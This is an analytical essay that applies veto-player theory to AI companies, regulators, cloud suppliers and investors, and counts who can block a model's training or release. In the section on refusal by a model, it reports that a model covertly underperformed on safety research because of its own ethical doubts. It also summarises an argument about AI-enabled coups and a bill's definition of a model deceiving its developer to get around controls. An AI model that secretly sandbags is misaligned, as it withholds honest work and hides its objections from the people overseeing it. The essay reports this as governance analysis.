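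In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The accounts differ on whether what remains is still a preparedness team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team had the whole picture any more, but by OpenAI's account Jain would have it.

The dispute doesn't affect the number of vetoes, because the team had no veto, but it does matter for what other people know. If the specialists work separately and nobody combines their findings, a board committee with a binding veto could approve a model whose risks look tolerable one by one but not together. Counting only who votes would not show this change.

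Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The merger might bring safety staff into projects earlier, when their advice is most useful. It could also make them less independent, because the executive responsible for making models more capable also oversees the people who may want to hold those models back. A safety team in that position could have a formal veto and still be reluctant to use it.

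### Staff who refuse to work

No charter gives a developer's employees a vote on its models, but a company can't train a model if nobody will do the work. This unwritten veto has some advantages over a board's. Management needs the staff's cooperation whether or not it asks their opinion, and no court has to enforce a resignation. But a refusal works only if enough people join in. If one engineer won't work on a training run, the company can replace them and the run goes ahead.

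Suppose a company has n equally skilled employees and a project needs any k of them. The project stops only when fewer than k are willing to work, so blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. If the company has 700 employees and the project needs 500, blocking it takes 201 refusals. In November 2023, about 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, the remaining 30 could not have carried out any project that needed more than 30 people.

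Because employees are not interchangeable, one who understands a crucial system, or holds the only credentials for it, may be able to block a project alone until the company finds a replacement. Employees who can't block a project alone need to coordinate. The OpenAI employees took only three days to organise, but they all knew about Altman's dismissal and had an offer of jobs elsewhere. People who have doubts about a secret model may not know who shares them, and may not have another job offer.

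The companies' safety frameworks offer limited help to employees who refuse work. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 per cent for its commitments to people who speak up, which include anonymous reporting, a policy against retaliation, and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage public safety concerns. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Even Anthropic's commitments cover reporting a breach of its safety policy, which is different from refusing an assignment.

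AI could remove the need for these employees. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power. People who try to take power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do that work and obey whoever controls them, a leader no longer needs those people's consent. The study is about control of countries, but the same reasoning applies inside an AI company, where the leaders may have access to the most capable systems before anyone else.

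In the example above, suppose AI reduced the number of people the project needs from 500 to 20. Blocking the project would then take 681 refusals instead of 201, and even a repeat of the 2023 letter would not be enough.

Anthropic's figures suggest that work at the company is shifting quickly to AI. In October 2026 Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

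These numbers measure what Claude does, not what Anthropic could do without its staff. Engineers still direct and review the work, and humans supervise the research that Claude leads. If that supervision is indispensable and only a few people can provide it, automation might strengthen the veto for a while, because those few could stop a project without organising hundreds of colleagues. But they would also be easier to pay off or replace than a whole workforce, and they would lose their veto once the company could do without them.

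One reasonable choice is to score the workforce as a conditional veto that works only if enough people refuse together. Since no document grants this veto, it should be listed separately, alongside the effective count. The score should also be dated, because one from early 2026 could be wrong by the end of the year.

### Refusal by a model

If AI systems do the work in place of staff, their refusal can obstruct a project, but it is a poor candidate for a veto. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Nobody can weigh a hidden objection or correct the model's mistake, and in this case the work it held back was meant to make AI safer. An open refusal would be easier to count, but it would still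 be a nominal veto, because the developer could retrain the model or give the task to another one. It could bind the developer only if somebody else had to agree to the retraining, and then that person would be the veto player.

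## Testing governments, cloud suppliers and investors

A chief executive can't dismiss a regulator, a judge or the owner of a rented data centre, so a body outside the company can be more independent than an internal safety committee. But it usually has less information. A committee may see test results while a model is still in training, whereas an outsider may not know the model exists until the company announces it.

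### Four kinds of power

"Oversight" covers several powers that affect a count of veto players differently. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the outside body does nothing.

| Power | If the outside body does nothing | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The model stays unreleased | Adds a veto over release |
| Order to withdraw after release | The model stays on the market | Adds a way to halt the model |
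| Duty to notify or publish | The release goes ahead once the company has filed | Adds no veto, but informs others |
| Informal pressure | The company does what it had planned | Adds no veto, unless refusal brings a binding order |

An order to withdraw a model changes the status quo, because the model is already running, so it is not a veto over the model's release. A regulator that can order a halt provides a second way to stop the model, without the agreement of any of the company's own bodies, so its power belongs in the count for halting. The prospect of such an order may also discourage a release, but people may use the model for weeks before the order comes.

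### The federal review in the United States

In early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A June 2026 executive order had created a 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities before their public release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

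Within weeks the administration appeared to go further. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started to decide which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told it that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because the government could have a veto over who gets special access but not over general release.

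The administration finished a fuller framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Shortly before, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that one open question was whether the process was truly voluntary. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the process in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system, although it was still unclear which models it covered.

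Nobody can apply the tests for a real veto to a secret document, so the federal government's veto over release is "unknown" and adds either zero or one to a developer's count. The best evidence for counting one is that, by Parekh's account, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. After that, a company may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. The evidence for counting zero is the reported limit on the June order and the official's denial. A release over the administration's objection would help settle the question, as would a published order with a stated legal basis.

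### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

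The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is looser. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

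The accord doesn't give anyone a veto. It is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it but can't stop the release. The board committee comes closest to having a veto, since a company could require the committee's approval before any release. But the accord doesn't require companies to do this, and a company that did could later withdraw the power.

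The accord may still strengthen existing vetoes. An auditor that reports directly to a board committee gives the board a source of information other than the chief executive. How much this helps will depend on the auditor's contract, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and could try to influence its reports.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the federal government binding powers. None is law.

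| Bill | Main power over a model | Likely score if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A regulator must approve an advanced model before release | Real veto over public release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Conditional veto over public release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government can block dangerous models | Conditional veto over public release |
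| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | A way to halt a model |

Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would set up full licensing for advanced models and, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI itself advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

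The MONITOR Act would pass the tests most clearly because a company could not release a model without first getting a licence. A regulator with too few staff would still be a veto player, since doing nothing would keep the model off the market. The main practical objection to licensing is also that a regulator can block a release by doing nothing. If a safer replacement for a faulty model needed a licence too, a slow regulator could leave the faulty one in use for longer. An outsider should also check what would happen under any final text if the regulator missed a deadline. If silence counted as consent after, say, 60 days, the regulator would have only a right to object.

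Under the other two release bills, the government would have to act to stop a model. The SAFE AI Act covers more decisions than the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues report that its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. The government could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, restrict the inputs to development, or require a given level of human oversight. In their view, this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Of all the proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a veto over training runs. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

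The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act in November as a bipartisan measure (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act is still a discussion draft.

The FRONTIER Act was at first mainly about information. Its July version, which its sponsor has since revised, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed an annual audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. Companies would have had to report critical incidents, which *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The revised bill would let the government block dangerous models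 but sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have fewer grounds for defending their judgement when a company disputed it.

Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to verify a model's safety. Whether a verifier is a veto player depends on who chooses it. If the government assigns one verifier to each model and the model can't be released without its certificate, the verifier has a veto. But if the company may use any of five verifiers, the release is blocked only if all five refuse, and the company could keep asking until it found the most lenient.

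The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems that it considered capable of catastrophic harm. The technical requirement matters because a legal order to stop a model is of little use if the company cannot reliably carry it out.

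Giving two federal departments one power each would not necessarily create two independent checks. The president can dismiss both the secretary of commerce and the secretary of homeland security. If the president wants a model on the market and is willing to replace a secretary who disagrees, the two departments are closer to one veto player than to two.

The prospects for these bills are uncertain. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

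### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a company that has met its reporting duties to get anyone's permission before going ahead.

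California's fines make it more expensive for a company to break its published promises, but the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Violations are also hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have agreements with OpenAI, but these bind only that company.

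Congress could override both laws, but it has hesitated to do so. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would have overridden state laws and given the federal government power to block unsafe models. That exchange would have added a veto player to the count, because it would have replaced reporting duties with a power to block models. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

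### A request to stop research

In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes, reportedly put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic without issuing an order. It asked them to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in the methods that keep data secret.

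The companies replied publicly on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

They may have refused the main request and offered something smaller. They may have already restricted access and would have added the safeguards anyway, in which case the request changed nothing. Or they may have agreed to more in private than they announced. The statement fits all three explanations, so we can't tell from it how much influence the NSA had. It does show that a request from a powerful agency doesn't always lead to a public commitment to comply.

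The government's own position may have weakened the request. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post reported. A company is more likely to resist a request to stop when officials are also telling the public not to worry.

On this evidence, the NSA's veto over the research is nominal because the request was not binding. That could change if refusal had consequences. A government can withhold contracts, start an investigation or issue an order under some other law, and a company that expects this may comply with a request it could lawfully ignore. Anyone scoring informal pressure should therefore look for a specific threat that the government has the power to carry out, because otherwise it's too easy to attribute every cautious decision to pressure.

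### The European Union

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model already on the market restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

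A developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. Before the Commission requests a withdrawal, its AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments from those talks binding.

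The Commission easily passes the test of independence, since no developer can dismiss it. Enforcement is more doubtful. A company with €40 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, which it might decide to pay if withdrawing its best model would cost more. Ignoring the Commission would also damage the company's position in a market of about 450 million people. But even if the company withdrew the model from Europe, it could still sell it elsewhere.

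The Commission therefore counts as one of the players that can halt a model in Europe. It doesn't have a veto over training, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also seems to exclude most purely internal use.

### China

On paper, China's main rules for generative AI don't require approval before release. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An earlier draft required them to do this before offering the service to the public, but the final text omits the word "before". The separate rules on algorithms give a provider ten working days to file after a service starts.

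In practice the process works much more like a licence. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examine a company's service before it can complete its registration, and the regulator publishes lists of registered services. Companies wait for registration before opening a chatbot to the general public. Baidu, for example, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. The text alone therefore understates the regulator's power, unlike a company's internal documents, which tend to overstate a committee's power.

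The regulator's power over a public launch passes the tests for a real veto. The company has to ask, it can't dismiss the regulator, and the regulator can order a service to stop. But Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the regulator has no veto under these measures over a training run or internal deployment. It is also doubtful whether publishing a model's weights for others to download counts as offering a service.

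The regulator's aims matter as much as its power to refuse. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the registration process focuses on what a chatbot tells its users. A regulator could reject a harmless model for its political answers and approve one that is dangerously good at hacking. It would still be a veto player, because Tsebelis's definition doesn't depend on motives, but its veto would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

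### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

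Filing a suit does not stop the work, so neither the nonprofits nor the court is a veto player yet. The court would become one if it issued an injunction ordering the companies to stop training certain models. The pause would then be the status quo, and the companies would need the court's agreement, or a successful appeal, to resume. A court order also passes the tests of enforcement and independence better than almost any other check, because a judge can punish a company for disobeying and the company can't replace the judge.

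A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must show that the practice it challenges caused it to lose money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a possible future disaster. Judges are also likely to hesitate to halt an entire line of research under a general consumer law. Courts are best scored as conditional veto players, because they can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case and wins.

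Developers could also go to court to challenge a Commission fine or a licence refusal under the MONITOR Act. A judge who suspended the decision would remove a veto instead of adding one.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

Frontier models need enormous computing power, and many developers rent much of it. A cloud company that switched off a developer's servers could stop a training run, and any service on the same machines, within minutes.

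Cloud contracts often let the supplier suspend a customer. Amazon's standard agreement lets it do so immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon or anyone else to liability. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's warning before cutting it off over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. But large AI developers usually negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may restrict suspension much more tightly than the standard terms do.

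Chip makers' leverage works more slowly. Nvidia can refuse to sell a developer more chips, but those already delivered normally keep working, so a refusal would hold back the next generation of models more than the current one. In the strongest example of this power, the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, whether or not chip makers wanted to sell. Chip makers only carry out the government's veto in that case.

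The number of suppliers also matters. Suppose a developer rents from three cloud companies and needs any two of them for a training run. Blocking the run would take two refusals, so no single supplier has a veto. If only one supplier has a data centre large enough for the run, that supplier does have a veto. Developers have been moving towards using several suppliers. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for its cloud computing, but in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. A developer that owns its data centres depends less on cloud companies, though it still needs chips and electricity.

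A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it usually can't see whether the customer's new model is good at designing weapons unless the developer shares its test results. To use its power for safety, a supplier would need a contract requiring the developer to share those results before the release.

### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI's table

Microsoft once had such an arrangement with OpenAI. In the safety policies it published for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. The board was supposed to review any model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on, before the model's first release. If release required the board's approval, and approval required both companies' representatives to agree, then Microsoft could veto the release of OpenAI's most capable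 models.

The joint board's record suggests that the veto was at best conditional. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft had tested the model in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's own directors learned of the test only because an employee mentioned it to one of them. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

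If this account is right, the procedure failed the test of whether the company must ask. Microsoft, one of the two companies responsible for the safety check, went around it, and OpenAI's directors couldn't enforce the rule because nobody told them it had been broken. As OpenAI's main investor and cloud supplier, Microsoft had more leverage than any internal safety team, but it also wanted to put GPT-4 into its own search engine.

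### Why a supplier may never say no

A supplier that cuts off a large developer also hurts itself. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in future revenue from commercial contracts, about 45 per cent (roughly $280 billion) of it from OpenAI. Microsoft could rent some of that computing to other customers if OpenAI disappeared, but probably not all of it at the same price. Its large stake in OpenAI would also lose value. Other suppliers have similar ties. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

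This mutual dependence makes a threat to cut off supply less believable. If both sides would lose billions, the developer can reasonably expect the supplier to back down unless there is a crisis. The supplier may still get its way on prices or delivery dates, because it can apply pressure on those without ending the relationship.

A supplier worried about safety might still not refuse, because cutting the developer off could be too expensive. Let R be what the supplier would lose by doing so, p the chance that a release causes a disaster, and L the supplier's own loss if it does. A supplier that cares only about money will refuse when pL is greater than R. If R is $50 billion, p is 1 per cent and L is $1 trillion, the expected loss from a disaster is $10 billion, which is less than R, so the supplier lets the release go ahead.

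Suppose the disaster would cost the whole world $20 trillion. The expected loss to the world is then $200 billion, four times what the supplier would lose by refusing. The world would be better off with a refusal unless the release brought other benefits large enough to make up the difference, but most of the harm would fall on people who don't own shares in the supplier. L also can't exceed what the supplier is worth. These numbers are invented, and suppliers' managers may care about more than money, but with any realistic figures the supplier would lose less from the disaster than the world would. That gap may help explain why the clearest cases of suppliers cutting customers off, such as Parler, involve customers who brought in little revenue.

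A supplier that wants every release the chief executive wants is absorbed, so it drops out of the effective count for releases. Even so, a supplier could use its power for reasons unrelated to safety. Google, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, so it could have a commercial motive to slow an Anthropic release. An analyst should therefore record a supplier's power to block separately from its likely reasons for using it.

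### Investors

Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to block certain decisions, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank above theirs or changing the charter. These rights can be real vetoes, and courts will enforce them. But they protect the value of the investment and don't usually cover training runs or releases. Some developers also limit investors' formal power, as Anthropic has by issuing non-voting shares to business partners.

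An investor without a vote can still attach conditions to its money. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI, it could reduce the amount by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't complete a planned restructuring by the end of the year. An investor could in principle set a safety condition too, such as releasing each payment only after an outside auditor had approved the company's safeguards. That would be a conditional veto over spending the money, and its strength would depend on how badly the company needed the payment and whether another investor would provide it without the condition.

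Financial pressure can also make it harder for a developer to pause a training run. A developer that has committed to buying a fixed amount of computing may have to pay for it even during the pause, and investors who expect fast growth may object to the lost revenue. Suppliers and investors can have this effect without a formal veto. Microsoft similarly had no seat on OpenAI's board when its job offers helped bring Altman back.

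## Turning the list into a number

After testing every check on a decision, an analyst has a list of real, conditional and unknown vetoes. Counting every entry can still overstate how constrained the developer is, because some veto players may be the same people under another name or may never disagree with each other.

### Absorption

To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. If the same coalition of parties always controls one of them, he replaces that institution with the coalition's parties. Then he applies the absorption rule, which removes every player that adds no constraint.

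The second step can raise a company's count. A five-member board that decides by majority is one collective veto player as long as any three directors might form the majority. If the same three always form it and never seek other votes, each of them has a veto, so the board counts as three veto players. If all three take instructions from a founder, the founder is the only veto player.

Absorption lowers the count, most obviously when one party controls several bodies. If a single disciplined party held the US presidency and both chambers of Congress, Tsebelis would count the three institutions as one. Merkel (2003) shows in *Institutions and Reform Policy* how quickly control changed in Germany. When Gerhard Schröder's coalition took office in 1998, friendly state governments held 35 of the 69 votes in the second chamber, just enough to absorb it. By April 2002, after several state elections,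 friendly governments held 16 votes and the opposition held 35. The chamber had become a separate veto player on any bill that needed its consent, although its formal powers were the same. New appointments could change a company's board in the same way.

Some companies have a nonprofit parent with its own board. Suppose that each board has seven members, that six people sit on both, and that a release needs a majority of each. If four of those six vote for the release, both boards approve it. The second board can block a release the first has approved only if the six split three to three and the two remaining directors disagree. If all eight people voted by tossing coins, the second board would block 16 per cent of what the first approved. It would block 50 per cent if the boards shared no members, and 30 per cent if they shared four.

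The analyst must choose how much overlap is enough to count two boards as one. A simple rule is to count them once if the directors they share form a majority of each. This rule probably makes the count too low when the boards share four directors, so the analyst should also report the number of shared directors. Two boards with no members in common should still count once if the same person can appoint and remove a majority of each board.

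A player can also be absorbed because of its position. In the earlier example about weeks of testing, the chief executive wanted four weeks, the board five and the safety committee nine. The board makes no difference, because it prefers any change that both of the others prefer. *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* (Jahn 2013) gives the example of five players who want social spending of 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 per cent of GDP. Only the players at 31 and 35 matter, and the other three are absorbed.

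Tsebelis proves that, for any number of issues at once, a player located among the others cannot object to a change that all of them want. A straight cut through the midpoint of the line from the status quo to the new policy, at a right angle to that line, separates the players who prefer the new policy from those who prefer the status quo. If all the others prefer the new policy, they are on the same side of the cut. A player located among them must be on that side too, and therefore also prefers the new policy.

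People appointed by the other players may not share their positions. Ganghof describes how German parties and constitutional judges both accepted the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties wanted exceptions because they also had budgets and elections to think about, while the judges had to find a position they could defend in law. The court became a crucial veto player on tax even though politicians had chosen its members. A safety committee that shares the chief executive's general aims could likewise disagree about a particular release, especially if its members were personally liable for the consequences.

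### Three indices of countries

The checks score in the Database of Political Institutions is the closest thing to a plain count. Beck, Clarke and colleagues introduced the database, with data on 177 countries, in *New Tools in Comparative Political Economy* (2001). They gave a country without competitive legislative elections a score of one, regardless of its constitution, because formal checks there were "unlikely to be binding". Removing nominal vetoes from a company's count is a similar adjustment.

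*DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules. A country with competitive elections gets one point for having a chief executive and another if that executive won a competitive election. A presidential system also gets one point per legislative chamber, but it loses the chamber points if the president's party has a majority in the lower house and voters cannot choose between a party's candidates, which gives party leaders more control over those candidates. A parliamentary system gets points for the coalition parties the government needs for its majority. A country gets one more point if the opposition controls the legislature. A country whose president faces two independent chambers therefore scores at least four, although it has only three veto players.

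The score classifies preferences only as left, centre or right on economic policy. It adds a point for an allied party that is closer to the main opposition than to the president's party. The score rises in equal steps, so a fifth veto player adds as much as a second. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) explains this about an earlier version of the score.

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, built an index that rises in shrinking steps. He defined it as

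constraint = 1 − the expected range of policies that all veto players would accept in place of the status quo.

Henisz assumed, without measuring what the players wanted, that their ideal points and the status quo were independent random positions on a line from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely. Two players and a status quo make three points, which he placed at their average positions of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The points can come in six orders. In two of these, the status quo is in the middle, so the players want to move policy in opposite directions and the constraint is 1. In the other four, the status quo is at one end, both players accept a range of policies about 1/2 wide, and the constraint is 1/2. The average is (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2)/6, or 2/3.

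The same steps work for any number of players n from two upwards. The status quo comes at one end of the order with probability 2/(n + 1), and the players then agree on a range 2/(n + 2) wide. Multiplying the two gives

constraint = 1 − 4/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

This matches the values Henisz gives for two to five players: 2/3, 4/5, 13/15 and 19/21. He gives a single player a constraint of 0, because nobody can stop that player from getting exactly what it wants.

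He then adjusted the result for party control, using the chance F that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. With one chamber, the constraint is F × 2/3 if the executive's party controls it, because divisions make the chamber harder for the executive to manage. If the opposition controls it, the constraint is (1 − F) × 2/3, because divisions make the chamber easier to get around. When F is 1/4, the constraint is 1/6 under the executive's party and 1/2 under the opposition.

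These adjustments can matter more than the number of institutions. New Zealand's score for 1990 was 0.73 when Henisz treated its courts as independent, but 0.40 when he accounted for the judges' political alignment. Henisz (2015) also acknowledges in *POLCON_2005 Codebook* that the index leaves out agenda-setting and informal institutions. Both would be serious omissions for an AI company, where the chief executive usually decides what to propose and the staff have an unwritten veto.

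Jahn objected to using hypothetical preferences and built an index from the positions in parties' election manifestos. It measures the distance between the two veto players that are furthest apart, so absorbed players don't affect it. It covers 23 developed countries quarterly from 1950 to 2005, and both the players and their positions can change. For instance, it counts Belgium's senate only until 1993, when a reform reduced its powers. Parties publish manifestos only at elections, so Jahn had to estimate their positions in between.

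The indices agree surprisingly little. In Jahn's comparison, Tsebelis's own index, which gives each party a fixed position based on experts' judgements, had correlations of only 0.40 and 0.19 with two versions of Henisz's. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) Jahn also made two versions of the new index, the second of which included more presidents and second chambers. These had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of less than 0.6 with Tsebelis's index. How researchers measured preferences seems to have mattered much more than whether they added a few institutions. This would make a similar index of AI developers hard to build, since directors don't publish manifestos from which researchers could measure their preferences.

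### Why each extra player adds less

A simpler calculation shows why the number of veto players can be misleading. If n ideal points fall independently and at random on a line of length 1, they divide it into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). Of these gaps, n − 1 lie between the lowest and highest points, so the expected spread is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Veto players | Expected spread | Added by the last player | Henisz's constraint |
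|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 1/10 | 13/15 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/15 | 19/21 |

When policies lie on a line, the spread is the length of the unanimity core, the range of policies that the players cannot agree to change. The spread is therefore the chance that they cannot change a status quo placed at random. Henisz's figures are higher because he also counts it as a constraint when players can agree on a change but have fewer options than one player would have alone.

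If all the players share one ideal point, the spread is 0 however many there are. If three of five players always take the same position, the expected spread is 1/2, the same as for three players, rather than the 2/3 that the table gives for five. Real companies probably have less spread than the table suggests, because founders tend to choose directors who agree with them and directors tend to choose executives who agree with them.

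### The chance of stopping a bad release

Veto players who want the same thing can still catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a release is dangerous and each of four players has a 0.3 chance of noticing and blocking it. If they judge independently, all four miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so at least one blocks the release with probability 0.76. If they always act alike, the chance of a block is 0.3, the same as for one player. If they act alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance is the average of the two, 0.53. Two independent players would do almost as well, at 0.51.

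The players will also block some harmless releases. Suppose each does so 5 per cent of the time.

| How the four players act | Chance of blocking a bad release | Chance that a harmless release passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Alike half the time | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Always alike | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The value of adding players depends on how common bad releases are and how much harm they do. If 10 releases in 100 are bad, one player stops about three of them, along with four or five harmless ones. Four independent players stop about eight bad releases and 17 harmless ones. The extra players would be worth having if a bad release could kill people, but not if it would only embarrass the company.

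Management may also be able to resubmit a bad release after each refusal. If four independent players judged it afresh every time, it would get through within three attempts with probability 0.56. In practice the players would probably remember why they had refused, but that memory could be weaker if the board had changed or management had reworded the proposal.

These probabilities are made up, and there is no good data on the real ones. The calculation still gives the analyst a reason to look for whatever makes players act alike. Four bodies that read the same test report will all miss a danger that the report leaves out, even if they have different members and aims. A body that absorption removes from the count may still be useful if it has its own source of information, and the analyst should name any such body beside the count.

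### Three figures for each decision

For each decision, the most useful report gives the formal count, the effective count and the size of the smallest sufficient group. It also gives the evidence for each figure, so that a reader who disagrees with a scoring choice can change it.

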